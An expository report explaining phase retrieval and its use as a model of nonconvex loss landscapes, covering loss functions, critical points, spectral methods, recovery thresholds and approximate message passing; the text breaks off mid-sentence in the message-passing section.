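# Phase retrieval as a test problem for nonconvex optimisation

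## What is phase retrieval?

Phase retrieval is the problem of recovering an unknown signal from measurements that record the size of each reading but not its sign or phase. It comes from physics. A wave arriving at a detector has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position in the cycle of crests and troughs. Cameras, photographic film and the human eye respond to intensity, the square of the amplitude, and cannot measure the phase of light, as Shechtman, Eldar and colleagues (2014) explain in *Phase Retrieval with Application to Optical Imaging*. The missing phase matters because it carries much of the information about the structure of whatever scattered the wave. Astronomers and microscopists face the same problem, and engineers used phase retrieval to diagnose the flawed optics of the Hubble Space Telescope.

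Phase retrieval first arose in crystallography. Max von Laue discovered in 1912 that crystals diffract X-rays, and a year later W. H. Bragg and his son W. L. Bragg realised that the diffraction pattern could reveal the crystal's structure (Fannjiang and Strohmer, *The Numerics of Phase Retrieval*, 2020). The detector records intensities, which are the squared magnitudes of the Fourier transform of the crystal's electron density. The Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, and inverting it to recover the structure also requires their phases. In the early 1950s Herbert Hauptman and Jerome Karle developed equations that determine the phases from the intensities, work that earned them the 1985 Nobel Prize in Chemistry (*Herbert A. Hauptman*, Nobel Prize website).

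General-purpose algorithms came later. In 1972 R. W. Gerchberg and W. O. Saxton published a method that uses two intensity images of the same wave, one of the object and one of its diffraction pattern. It takes the Fourier transform of the current guess, replaces the magnitudes with the measured ones but keeps the phases, transforms back, does the same with the other image's magnitudes, and repeats. James Fienup adapted the idea to astronomy, where there is often a single intensity image plus the knowledge that brightness is never negative. Fienup (1982), in *Phase retrieval algorithms*, showed that one of these methods, error reduction, is closely related to steepest descent, the plain downhill search that the rest of this report studies. These methods often worked, but nobody could guarantee that they would find the right answer. In the early 2010s Emmanuel Candès, Thomas Strohmer and Vladislav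 Voroninski studied random measurements instead of those a real instrument makes, and proved that an efficient algorithm can recover the signal from them.

### The mathematical problem

Write θ* for the signal, a hidden vector of d real numbers. There are n known measurement vectors x₁, …, xₙ, each also of length d, and for each one the instrument records

yᵢ = (xᵢ · θ*)², for i = 1, …, n.

The task is to find θ* from the vectors xᵢ and the readings yᵢ. If the instrument recorded xᵢ · θ* without squaring it, this would be a system of linear equations, and d independent measurements would determine θ*. Squaring removes the sign of each measurement. Knowing the n signs would make the problem linear again, but there are 2ⁿ ways to assign them. For real numbers, the missing "phase" is only a plus or minus sign, and Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026) acknowledge in *Topological Exploration of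 High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* that "sign retrieval" would be the more accurate name.

Modelling physical waves requires the complex version, yᵢ = |⟨xᵢ, θ*⟩|², where the signal and the measurement vectors have complex entries and each measurement loses an angle instead of a sign. Most of the landscape theory uses the real version because it is simpler but still hard. The two versions have different thresholds, which can't be used interchangeably.

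The vectors θ* and −θ* produce identical readings, and in the complex case so does θ* multiplied by any complex number of modulus one. More data cannot remove this ambiguity, so "recovering the signal" always means recovering it up to a global sign or phase.

A case with d = 2 and three measurements can be solved by hand. Let the signal be (2, 1) and the measurement vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The readings are 2² = 4, 1² = 1 and (2 + 1)² = 9. The first reading means that the signal's first entry is 2 or −2, and the second means that its second entry is 1 or −1, which leaves four candidates: (2, 1), (−2, −1), (2, −1) and (−2, 1). The sum of the entries must square to 9, which rules out (2, −1) and (−2, 1) and leaves only the signal and its negative. Checking every candidate this way is infeasible with ten thousand unknowns. *From Zero to Hero* (Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota, 2024)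 notes that phase retrieval is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time.

The main parameter of the problem is the sampling ratio α = n/d, the number of measurements per unknown. In the example above, α is 1.5. For a 100 × 100 image, d is 10,000, so a sampling ratio of 2 means 20,000 measurements. A later section discusses the values of α at which recovery becomes possible.

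### Real instruments and random measurements

In a diffraction experiment, the measurement vectors must be the rows of a Fourier transform, which makes the problem harder than the general statement suggests. When d = 2, these vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the signal (2, 1) gives readings of 9 and 1. The vector (1, 2), which is the same signal shifted by one place, gives the same readings, so repeating the exposure cannot distinguish the two. Shifts and mirror images always share a Fourier intensity pattern, and crystallographers can accept this ambiguity, since a molecule is the same molecule wherever it sits. But in general, infinitely many other signals with no simple relation to the true one also share the pattern.

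Counting equations leads to the same conclusion. A single Fourier pattern gives d readings for d unknowns, so α = 1, and for a real signal the intensities at opposite frequencies are equal, so only about half of the readings are independent. Experimenters add the missing information by using prior knowledge (the object lies inside a known region, or its density is never negative) or taking more exposures. In coded illumination, they photograph the object under several known masks, and α equals the number of images. Ptychography, a related method, scans a beam over overlapping patches of the specimen.

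The theory in this report instead assumes Gaussian measurements, in which every entry of every xᵢ is an independent draw from a normal distribution. *Phase Retrieval* (Dong, Valzania and colleagues, 2022) treats these as one of four families of measurement, and they have physical counterparts, such as imaging through a medium that scatters light many times. Their main advantage is that they simplify the mathematics. A Gaussian vector has no preferred direction, so only the angle between the signal and an estimate matters. Let θ* be the signal and θ an estimate, both of length one, and write y* = x · θ* and ŷ = x · θ for their projections on the same measurement vector x. Then ŷ and y* are standard normal variables whose correlation is the cosine of that angle. Questions about a surface in ten thousand dimensions therefore often reduce to averages over these two variables.

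It is doubtful how much of the theory for random measurements applies in the laboratory. Approximate message passing (AMP), an iterative algorithm for random linear models whose accuracy theorists can predict at every step, is conjectured to be the best efficient method for Gaussian measurements, but Dong and colleagues report that it performs very poorly on a plain Fourier matrix. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability of Sparse Crystallographic Phase Retrieval*, make the same point about the convex methods of the 2010s, whose guarantees depend on random measurements. Their own results for the crystallographic problem need further assumptions. For a real signal on a periodic grid of d points, they prove a quantitative form of local stability when the signal has at most about √d non-zero entries in random positions, and a global form when those entries are also nonnegative. The Gaussian thresholds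 in the later sections are best read as exact results about a model and only a rough guide to real diffraction experiments.

### Three loss functions

An algorithm needs a score to improve. The usual one is a loss, an average over the measurements of some mismatch between ŷ and y*:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(ŷᵢ, y*).

The detector records only y, the square of y*, so ℓ can depend on y* only through y. Three choices of ℓ are common in the literature.

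The intensity loss compares squares: ℓ = ((x · θ)² − y)², or (ŷ² − (y*)²)² in the other notation. It is a polynomial of degree four in θ, so it is smooth everywhere. *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2020) uses it to study gradient descent. This loss is the natural choice when the detector adds Gaussian noise to each intensity.

The amplitude loss, ℓ = (|x · θ| − √y)², compares absolute values. According to McRae (2026), in *Phase retrieval via overparametrized nonconvex optimization*, it often converges faster and needs fewer measurements in practice, and it approximates the correct likelihood when the noise comes from counting photons. Its drawback is that it is not differentiable where x · θ = 0. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *The global landscape of phase retrieval I*, proposed two perturbed versions of this loss and proved that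 these behave well.

The normalised loss divides the intensity loss by roughly the size of the reading:

ℓ = (ŷ² − (y*)²)² / (a + (y*)²), with a a positive constant.

The denominator is there because a few outliers can dominate the intensity loss. A standard normal variable exceeds 4 in absolute value about once in 16,000 draws, so a data set of 20,000 readings will typically contain one or two such projections. The table shows the effect of one such projection when the estimate has projection ŷ = 0, with a = 1 in the normalised loss.

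| Loss | ℓ for a typical reading, y* = 1 | ℓ for a rare reading, y* = 4 | Second derivative in ŷ at ŷ = 0, y* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 1 | 256 | −64 |
| Amplitude | 1 | 16 | none (kink) |
| Normalised | 0.5 | about 15 | about −3.8 |

Under the intensity loss, a single rare reading weighs as much as 256 typical ones, compared with about 30 under the normalised loss. The last column matters even more for the theory. The second derivative of the intensity loss with respect to ŷ is 12ŷ² − 4(y*)², which has no lower limit because y* can be arbitrarily large. Dividing the loss by a + (y*)² keeps the second derivative above −4 for every reading. In a large random problem, that bound gives the spectrum of curvatures a sharp lower edge, which the calculations of Bonnaire and colleagues and of Maillard and colleagues require.

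Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) introduced the division in *The global landscape of phase retrieval II* to remove a logarithmic factor from the amount of data that proofs for the intensity loss required. They tried three denominators, one of which, β‖θ‖² + (y*)², gives exactly the normalised loss with a = β on vectors of length one. The three losses are zero at the same points on noiseless data, but their surfaces and thresholds differ, and changing a also changes the thresholds. A result such as "gradient descent succeeds above α = 7" is therefore incomplete unless the loss is specified.

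### Landscapes, descent and recovery

Picture the loss as the height of a landscape over the space of estimates. The landscape of a convex function is a single bowl, where walking downhill always leads to the bottom. Phase retrieval does not have such a landscape, and the proof takes two lines:

L(θ*) = L(−θ*) = 0, so convexity would force L(0) ≤ ½L(θ*) + ½L(−θ*) = 0.

But the midpoint 0 predicts a reading of zero every time, so L(0) > 0 as soon as any reading is not zero.

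Phase retrieval can be turned into a convex problem by searching for a matrix instead of θ* itself. The readings are quadratic in θ* but linear in the d × d matrix of products of its entries, and PhaseLift, the method of Candès, Strohmer and Voroninski, searches over such matrices. This makes the problem much larger. For the 100 × 100 image, the number of unknowns grows from 10,000 to 100 million. Researchers therefore also study when descent methods work directly on the original nonconvex objective.

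Gradient descent is that walk. At each step it computes the gradient, the vector of first derivatives that points uphill most steeply, and moves a little the opposite way:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ), where η is a small step size.

For the intensity loss, the gradient is (4/n) Σᵢ (ŷᵢ² − yᵢ) ŷᵢ xᵢ. Each measurement contributes a term along its own vector xᵢ, in proportion to the gap between the predicted and recorded intensities. Most of the theory also fixes the length of θ by correcting each step to keep θ on a sphere. This loses little, because with standard Gaussian measurements the average reading approaches the squared length of the signal, so the length is easy to estimate and only the direction is hard to find. In the limit of tiny steps, the path of θ becomes a smooth curve called gradient flow.

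Gradient descent can stop only at critical points, where the gradient is zero. The type of critical point depends on the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the point is a local minimum, lower than everything near it. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle, like a mountain pass. Each negative eigenvalue corresponds to a direction in which the surface curves downhill, so a small nudge in that direction restarts the descent. A local minimum other than ±θ* is called bad or spurious, and gradient descent cannot escape it.

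In the small example, the measurement vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the readings are 4, 1 and 9. The intensity loss, summed over the three measurements with no constraint on length, has exactly five critical points. The origin is a local maximum with loss 98. The signal θ* and its negative have loss zero. The other two, (4/3, −5/3) and its negative, are saddles with loss about 87. At these saddles, the eigenvector for the negative eigenvalue makes a cosine of about 0.99 with the signal, so the loss curves downward in a direction nearly parallel to it. The loss has no local minima other than the signal and its negative, and gradient descent from the wrong candidate (2, −1) converges to (2, 1).

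If we shrink the vector (1, 1) to (1/3, 1/3), the corresponding reading falls from 9 to 1, and the three readings still determine the signal up to sign by the same argument as before. But a bad minimum appears at about (2.01, −0.94), with loss about 0.78, and gradient descent from (2, −1) now ends there. The measurement that distinguishes (2, 1) from (2, −1) now contributes too little to the loss to outweigh the other two. Gradient descent can therefore fail even when the data determine the signal, and much of the later theory is about this gap.

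In high dimension, listing critical points one by one is impractical, so theorists track a single number instead, the overlap q, which is the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the signal θ*. It is ±1 when the estimate is exactly right up to sign, and 0 when the estimate contains no information about the signal. Theorists call the set of estimates with q = 0 the equator, and θ* and −θ* the poles.

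Weak recovery means finding an estimate whose overlap with the signal, in absolute value |q|, stays above some positive constant as d grows. An overlap of 0.1 is enough if it does not shrink with d. Strong recovery means finding the signal itself, with |q| equal to 1 or tending to 1. Dong and colleagues also require, in their definition of weak recovery, that the procedure run in time polynomial in d, because an exhaustive search is impractical.

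Weak recovery is a sensible standard because a random start is almost orthogonal to the signal. If θ is chosen uniformly at random on the unit sphere, then by symmetry its overlap with the signal has the same distribution as any one of its d coordinates. The squares of those coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the overlap is typically about 1/√d in size. For the 100 × 100 image that is 0.01, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 89.4 degrees from the signal or its negative. At a million unknowns it is 0.001. Any algorithm that starts at random and ends at the signal must first increase this small overlap to a size that does not shrink as d grows.

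## Why is it used as a model of hard landscapes?

Machine-learning practitioners routinely minimise nonconvex losses with gradient descent and its variants, usually with good results. General theory does not explain this success. It guarantees little more than convergence to a critical point, and a nonconvex loss with many unknowns can have a huge number of bad, or spurious, minima. Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir found in 2017 that spurious minima are common in two-layer neural networks, and Sarao Mannelli and colleagues cite this among the results in which gradient descent works even though good and bad minima coexist.

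Phase retrieval shows the same puzzle in a problem simple enough for theorists to analyse. Sun, Qu and Wright (2016), in *A Geometric Analysis of Phase Retrieval*, fixed one complex signal with 100 entries and one set of about 2,300 random measurements. They ran gradient descent on the intensity loss from 100 random starting points, and every run seemed to end at the signal. They called this a "curious experiment" because people usually picture a nonconvex loss as having many bad local minima.

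### Two explanations

One explanation for why descent works is that the bad minima vanish given enough data, which theorists call trivialisation. The signal and its negative are then the only minima left, so any descent method that can escape saddles will find one of them from any start. Sun and colleagues proved that this happens for the intensity loss with complex Gaussian measurements once n exceeds a constant times d log³ d. Bonnaire and colleagues say trivialisation "cannot be the whole story", because descent can also work while bad minima are still there.

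In the other explanation, the bad minima remain. Each minimum has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which descent ends there. Basins differ in size, and in high dimension the largest ones can contain a random start with probability close to 1. Success therefore depends on whether the minima with the largest basins are stable, and the other minima hardly matter, however numerous they are. With enough data, the minima with the largest basins acquire a downhill direction toward the signal, so gradient descent leaves them and recovers the signal, even if exponentially many other bad minima remain. This account comes from work on matrix–tensor PCA, in which the signal is hidden in a noisy matrix and a noisy tensor.

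The weak point of this argument is that nobody can yet calculate the sizes of the basins in a landscape like this. In the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics*, Bonnaire, Ghio and colleagues (2023) infer that the trapping minima have large basins from their being the most numerous and very flat. Maillard and colleagues likewise assume only as a working hypothesis that the most numerous minima trap the dynamics.

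Both explanations predict that gradient descent succeeds with enough data, but they differ on how much it needs. If it works only because the bad minima have gone, it should start to work at the sampling ratio where the last of them vanishes. If instability explains its success, it should start to work at a lower ratio, while many bad minima remain. Testing this requires a problem for which theorists can calculate both ratios and then run the algorithm.

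### A single neuron learning from a copy of itself

Machine-learning theorists treat phase retrieval as a very small neural network. An artificial neuron computes the weighted sum x · θ of its input vector x, then applies a fixed function σ, called its activation. If σ(z) = z², the output is (x · θ)², which is an intensity reading.

In the teacher–student setup, a neuron with weights θ*, the teacher, labels n random inputs. A second neuron of the same form, the student, starts with random weights, and gradient descent adjusts them until its outputs match the labels. Each part of phase retrieval then has a counterpart in learning:

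| Phase retrieval | Neural-network reading |
|---|---|
| Measurement vector xᵢ | Training input |
| Reading yᵢ | Label |
| Signal θ* | Teacher's weights |
| Estimate θ | Student's weights |
| Sampling ratio α | Training examples per weight |
| Empirical loss | Training loss |
| Population loss | Expected loss on new examples |

Statisticians call a model single-index if the label depends on the input only through one projection x · θ*. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes the Gaussian version as "a standard sandbox" for studying feature learning, the process by which a network learns which directions of its input matter. In phase retrieval only one direction matters, and the student already has the right activation, so it only has to learn where θ* points.

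Matrix–tensor PCA is an unsupervised problem, with no input–label pairs. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues therefore turned to phase retrieval to test whether the instability account also holds when a neural network, however small, learns from examples.

### What a test problem needs

In phase retrieval, the experimenter draws the true signal θ* and can compute the overlap of any estimate with it. On the unit sphere, the error on new examples depends only on this overlap, so it is a complete measure of an estimate's quality. In a large network, nobody knows where the best weights are, so it is hard to say how bad a given minimum is.

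One reason to use phase retrieval as a model of hard landscapes is that its loss is a sum over data, as in machine learning, with one term for each measurement. Much of the theory of rugged landscapes grew out of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets. In the standard spin-glass models, the energy is a Gaussian random function, meaning that its values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution, fully determined by their means and correlations. Tensor PCA has a landscape of this kind. Maillard and colleagues point out that a training loss does not, because it adds up contributions from individual examples.

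Phase retrieval is useful as a model partly because a single parameter, α, the number of measurements per unknown, takes it from hard to easy. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues ran gradient descent on the intensity loss with 16,384 unknowns. At α = 6 the loss stayed well above zero, at α = 12 only some runs succeeded, and at α = 18 and 24 the loss fell quickly to zero. Matrix–tensor PCA, by comparison, has two parameters, both noise levels.

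The calculations also need a limit in which randomness averages out. As n and d grow together at fixed α, many random quantities converge to definite values, including the loss at a random start and, for the normalised loss, the lower edge of the Hessian's spectrum there. These limiting values can be computed exactly from averages over the pair (ŷ, y*).

Results in this limit vary in how secure they are. Maillard and colleagues describe their derivations as having the level of rigour customary in theoretical physics. Bonnaire, Ghio and colleagues derive equations for the dynamics. These hold over a time window that stays fixed as d grows, whereas leaving the equator takes time that grows like log d.

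A failure of gradient descent is interesting only if another method would have succeeded, and for phase retrieval the limits on what any method can do are known. For real, noiseless Gaussian measurements, no estimator beats random guessing below α = 0.5, and exact recovery is possible in principle above α = 1. Approximate message passing achieves it above α = 1.13. These limits concern the data and do not depend on a loss function. When gradient descent on the intensity loss fails at α = 6, the data contain far more information than recovery requires, so the cause must be the landscape or the algorithm.

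Finally, people should want to solve the problem for its own sake. Phase retrieval is used in imaging and also arises in statistics. *Gradient Descent with Random Initialization* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of mixed linear regression. Suppose a data set combines two groups whose responses depend on the inputs through opposite coefficient vectors, θ* and −θ*, and nobody recorded which group each observation belongs to. Squaring each response removes the unknown sign and leaves a phase retrieval problem.

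### The landscape with infinite data

The strongest reason for using phase retrieval is that its population loss has a simple formula, which shows what the surface looks like before the accidents of a particular data set distort it. Take θ and θ* on the unit sphere. Expanding the square in the intensity loss and averaging over the measurements gives

L = E[ŷ⁴] − 2E[ŷ²(y*)²] + E[(y*)⁴].

The fourth moment of a standard normal variable is 3, so the first and last terms are both 3. For the middle term, write ŷ = q y* + √(1 − q²) z, where z is a standard normal variable independent of y*. For a given y*, the average of ŷ² is q²(y*)² + 1 − q². Multiplying by (y*)² and averaging again gives 3q² + 1 − q² = 1 + 2q². Therefore

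L(q) = 3 − 2(1 + 2q²) + 3 = 4(1 − q²).

In any dimension, the loss falls steadily from 4 on the equator to 0 at the two poles, so the sphere has no bad minima. With a = 1, the average normalised loss also falls steadily, from about 1.93 on the equator to 0 at the poles.

Without the constraint on length, the calculation takes one more step. Write s for the squared length of θ and m for the inner product θ · θ*, and keep θ* at length one. The same moments give

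L(θ) = 3s² − 2s − 4m² + 3,

∇L(θ) = 4[(3s − 1)θ − 2m θ*].

A critical point must satisfy (3s − 1)θ = 2m θ*. If m is not zero, θ must be a multiple of θ*, so θ = mθ* and s = m². The equation becomes 3m² − 1 = 2, which gives m = ±1, the signal and its negative. If m is zero, either θ = 0 or s = 1/3. The second case gives every vector orthogonal to θ* with length 1/√3, which in three dimensions is a ring around the signal's axis. The Hessian, 4[(3s − 1)I + 6θθᵀ − 2θ*θ*ᵀ], where I is the identity matrix, distinguishes the critical points.

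| Critical point | Loss | Eigenvalues of the Hessian | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±θ* | 0 | 24 along θ*, 8 in all other directions | Global minima |
| Ring: θ orthogonal to θ*, squared length 1/3 | 8/3 | −8 along θ*, 8 along θ, 0 in the rest | Saddles |
| Origin | 3 | −12 along θ*, −4 in all other directions | Local maximum |

The zero eigenvalues at the saddles correspond to movement along the ring, where the loss is constant. At every critical point other than the signal and its negative, the loss curves downward most steeply along the signal's axis, so wherever descent could stall, there is a way out toward the signal or its negative.

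Chen and colleagues obtain the same critical points from a loss scaled by a quarter. In the complex version, the saddles have squared length 1/2. Sun and colleagues' illustration of the real case in two dimensions also gives 1/2, but the correct value for real data is 1/3.

Gradient flow on this averaged surface is easy to solve. On the unit sphere the overlap obeys

dq/dt = 8q(1 − q²),

so a small overlap grows exponentially, roughly as e^{8t}. From a random start it has to grow about a hundredfold in 10,000 dimensions and a thousandfold in a million, but the second takes only 1.5 times as long as the first. With unlimited data, gradient descent would solve phase retrieval easily from almost any start.

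The difficulty therefore comes entirely from having a finite number of measurements. The empirical loss is the smooth surface above plus a random error, and that error creates the bad minima. The error is small at any one point chosen in advance. With 40,000 measurements, the empirical loss at a given point on the equator is typically within about 0.06 of its average value of 4. But training can overfit by adjusting the student's 10,000 weights toward points where the error is large and negative, which lowers the training loss without turning the student toward the signal. When n is proportional to d, the amount of data per weight stays constant, so the problem does not go away as both grow.

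### A weak slope at the starting point

Overfitting has an early advantage because descent typically begins where the population loss is nearly flat. On the unit sphere, the slope of that loss toward the nearer pole is 8|q|√(1 − q²), which is zero on the equator and only about 8/√d at a typical random start.

Theorists describe this with the information exponent, the lowest power of q that appears in the population loss. A linear activation has exponent 1, so the slope of the loss does not shrink near the equator and even a random start has a strong pull toward the signal. The quadratic activation has exponent 2, so the pull is proportional to the overlap the student already has.

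The average slope has to compete with sampling error. For a starting point chosen independently of the data, each measurement contributes a random term to the gradient along the signal, and near the equator that term has a standard deviation of √192, or about 13.9. Averaging over n measurements leaves an error of about 13.9/√n. For a 100 × 100 image with α = 4, so that n = 40,000, the figures are:

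- average slope toward the signal: 8/√10,000 = 0.08
- typical sampling error in that slope: 13.9/√40,000 ≈ 0.07
- typical size of the whole gradient, over all 10,000 directions: about 6.9

The error is nearly as large as the slope and may have either sign. The gradient is more than 80 times larger than its average component toward the signal, and nearly all of it points in directions that help fit these particular measurements. Increasing d at fixed α does not help, because the slope and the error both shrink as 1/√d, so the ratio of slope to error stays at √(α/3). The slope clearly exceeds the error only if α grows.

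Chen and colleagues use a similar comparison to explain why gradient descent works when n exceeds d by a factor of some power of log d. They present it as a heuristic because it assumes that the estimate is independent of the measurements. This is true at the first step but not afterwards, because each later estimate depends on the data through the earlier steps. They note that it is easy to find points where the sampling error in this slope does not shrink as d grows. Most of their proof shows that gradient descent never reaches such points with this much data, but that guarantee does not apply at a fixed α.

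In their simulations, with α = 10 and up to 1,000 unknowns, the weak slope left the distance from the signal almost unchanged for the first few tens of steps. Meanwhile, the component of the estimate along the signal grew exponentially from its tiny initial value. Once that component dominated, the error fell geometrically, and the estimate was accurate to five digits within about 200 steps.

### What the model leaves out

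Researchers who use phase retrieval this way acknowledge its limits. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues single out the symmetry between θ* and −θ*, which creates an uninformative phase, a range of small α in which no method can do better than guessing. Linear regression of the readings on the measurement vectors fails however much data there is, since the average of y multiplied by any entry of x is zero. In most learning problems, plain linear regression already does better than guessing. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also rely on the symmetry in their method, because it lets them locate the minima that trap gradient descent by training on randomised labels. They expect their account to carry over to other problems with an uninformative phase, and they left problems without one for future work.

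The data are also idealised. The inputs are Gaussian, the labels contain no noise, and the student uses the teacher's activation, whereas real networks are trained on structured inputs and targets of unknown form. Bonnaire and colleagues expect the mechanism to hold for other losses, though with different thresholds. Their evidence comes from varying the constant a within the normalised family, which is a fairly narrow test.

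The student is also a single neuron with no more weights than it needs. Bonnaire, Ghio and colleagues call the gap between models like this and real networks an important open problem. They describe 2018 experiments in which Marco Baity-Jesi and colleagues trained networks to classify images. Networks with too few weights for their data slowed down and settled at a training loss above zero, much as glassy physical systems do, while networks with many more weights than they needed reached a training loss of zero. A single quadratic neuron with α above 1 has more examples than weights, so it resembles the networks that got stuck, whereas many of the networks whose success prompted the puzzle have many more weights than they need.

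## How few measurements can suffice?

For real, noiseless Gaussian measurements, weak recovery is possible above α = 1/2, exact recovery is possible in principle above α = 1, and AMP achieves exact recovery above about α = 1.13. The first two limits follow from what the measurements determine about the signal, while the third depends on how AMP works.

### What the readings determine

If the detector kept the signs and recorded xᵢ · θ* itself, every measurement would help from the start. With n = 0.1d measurements, the shortest vector that fits them all would have an overlap of about √0.1 ≈ 0.32 with the signal.

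Without the signs, the first d/2 measurements are worthless. Mondelli and Montanari (2017), in *Fundamental Limits of Weak Recovery with Applications to Phase Retrieval*, proved this by comparing pairs of possible signals. Pairs of unit vectors with overlap m are rare in high dimension, and their density falls off roughly as (1 − m²)^{d/2}. But vectors that point in similar directions are more likely to agree on a reading, and for one noiseless measurement a suitably weighted version of that advantage equals 1/(1 − m²). Over n measurements the two effects multiply to

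(1 − m²)^{d/2 − n}.

If n is less than d/2, the exponent is positive and the product is largest at m = 0. Nearly all pairs of vectors that fit the same readings are then orthogonal, so the candidates point in every direction and no estimator can do better than guessing. Once n exceeds d/2, the greater chance that overlapping vectors fit the same readings outweighs their rarity. The proof assumes a signal drawn uniformly at random and takes the limit of vanishing noise.

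Exact recovery needs about one measurement per unknown. With n = d, each of the 2^d ways of assigning signs gives a linear system with its own solution, so 2^{d−1} candidates fit the measurements perfectly, counting a vector and its negative once. One more measurement almost surely rules out all but the true one, as the third did in the two-dimensional example. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, showed that d measurements are enough if the experimenter already knows the signal's length, because only one candidate has that length. Otherwise, under mild assumptions about the length, every method that uses d measurements fails with probability at least of order 1/d².

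This count applies to a signal that has no special relation to the measurement vectors. Requiring one set of vectors to work for every signal roughly doubles it, to α = 2 for real signals and 4 for complex ones, according to Stojnic (2025), in *Optimal spectral initializers impact on phase retrieval phase transitions*. For real signals, 2d − 2 measurement vectors can be split into two groups of d − 1. Some nonzero vector u is orthogonal to every vector in the first group, and some nonzero v to every vector in the second. The signals u + v and u − v then give identical readings, because their projections are opposite on the first group and equal on the second. Such pairs exist whenever n is at most 2d − 2, but once n exceeds d, a randomly chosen signal almost never belongs to one.

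### The spectral method

For weak recovery, a very short algorithm reaches the limit of 1/2. Choose a function T that turns each reading into a weight, form the d × d matrix

M = (1/n) Σᵢ T(yᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

and take its leading eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue, as the estimate. For any unit vector v, the quantity vᵀMv is the average of T(yᵢ)(xᵢ · v)². The leading eigenvector is therefore the direction in which the weighted squared projections are largest on average.

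With T(y) = y and unlimited data, the average of y(x · v)² is 1 + 2q², by the same calculation as for the population loss. This is 3 at the signal and 1 on the equator, so the signal is the leading eigenvector by a wide margin.

With limited data, the choice T(y) = y fails because of rare large readings. If d is 10,000 and n is 20,000, a reading of 16 is likely to occur. The squared length of its measurement vector is about 10,000, so this one term adds about 16 × 10,000/20,000 = 8 to the average in the vector's own direction, well above the 3 in the signal's direction. The leading eigenvector then points along a measurement vector whose overlap with the signal is only about 0.04. Early proofs for T(y) = y required n of order d log³ d, and later ones d log d. Discarding readings above a cutoff reduced the requirement to a constant times d.

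Mondelli and Montanari found the function with the lowest possible threshold. For real signals it is

T(y) = (y − 1)/(y + √(2α) − 1).

This function never exceeds 1, so no single large reading can dominate, and it is negative for readings below the average of 1. At α = 2 the weight is −1 for y = 0, zero for y = 1 and 0.8 for y = 9. At α = 0.6 the weight for y = 0 is about −10.5. A tiny reading means the signal is nearly orthogonal to that measurement vector, and a negative weight pushes the estimate away from the vector. Earlier methods used only nonnegative weights, which Mondelli and Montanari showed cannot reach the limit. With their T, the method achieves weak recovery at every α above 1/2, and no choice of T works at or below 1/2.

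They also tested the method on simulated measurements closer to real optics, using coded diffraction patterns (Fourier intensities taken through random masks) of a photograph of Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus*. Their weights gave a good estimate of the picture at α = 4, while the earlier truncated method needed α = 12 for a similar result.

### The BBP transition

The spectral method starts to work abruptly because of the BBP transition, a general property of large random matrices named after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché. Even if the weights were independent of the signal, the eigenvalues of M would spread over a band with a sharp upper edge. The signal adds a bias in one direction. While the bias is weak compared with the randomness, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the band, and the overlap of its eigenvector with the signal tends to zero as d grows. Beyond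 a critical strength, the largest eigenvalue leaves the band and its eigenvector has a positive overlap with the signal.

Mondelli and Montanari's formulas give the edge of the band, the largest eigenvalue and the overlap in the limit of large d. With their T, the edge is exactly 1/α. Solving the remaining equations numerically gives these values:

| α | Edge of the band | Largest eigenvalue | Overlap with the signal |
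|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.667 | 1.670 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.037 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.605 | 0.70 |

At α = 0.6 the isolated eigenvalue is only 0.2 per cent above the band, but its eigenvector already has an overlap of 0.20 with the signal. The readings are biased toward the signal at every α, but below the transition the bias does not show up in the leading eigenvector.

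Mondelli and Montanari point out that the function with the lowest threshold does not always give the best overlap when α is well above that threshold. At α = 2, the same formulas give an overlap of about 0.80 for T(y) = 1 − 1/y with its extreme values trimmed, compared with 0.70 in the table.

The Hessian of a loss is also a weighted sum of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, so the same transition can create a downhill direction toward the signal at a point on the landscape. This matters for gradient descent, which later sections discuss.

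Gradient methods of the Wirtinger flow type usually start from a spectral estimate. Stojnic reports that they need α of about 2.1 in practice, while the spectral method alone needs about 10. *Learning single index model with gradient descent* (Chen and Shen, 2025) reports that, with enough data, gradient descent from a spectral estimate typically comes close to the signal in a number of steps that does not grow with n. From a random start, the number of steps grows like log n.

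### How approximate message passing works

AMP alternates between an estimate of the signal, v, with d entries, and a prediction of the n signed projections, u. To keep the formulas simple, scale the signal to length √d and let X be the matrix with rows xᵢ/√d, which leaves the readings unchanged. One round of the algorithm is

v_new = Xᵀh(u, y) − c v,

u_new = X v_new − h(u, y).

The function h acts on each measurement separately. Up to an overall scale it is

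h(u, y) = √y · tanh(ρu√y) − ρu/(1 + ρ²),

where ρ measures how much signal the current estimate contains. The first term is the best guess of the signed projection from the reading and the prediction together. The reading fixes the size, √y, and the tanh, which lies between −1 and 1, is the expected sign. The second term is the best guess from the prediction alone, so h is what the reading adds. If ρ = 1, u = 0.5 and y = 4, the first guess is 2 × tanh(1) ≈ 1.52 and the second is 0.25.

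The subtracted terms, −c v and −h(u, y), are called Onsager corrections. Every round uses the same matrix X, so the errors of one round would otherwise feed back into the next. The corrections cancel the leading part of this feedback. As a result, the estimate after each round behaves like

v ≈ ρθ* + standard Gaussian noise,

and its overlap with the signal is ρ/√(1 + ρ²). Theorists can therefore follow the whole algorithm through one number. This description is called state evolution. With μ = ρ², each round replaces μ by

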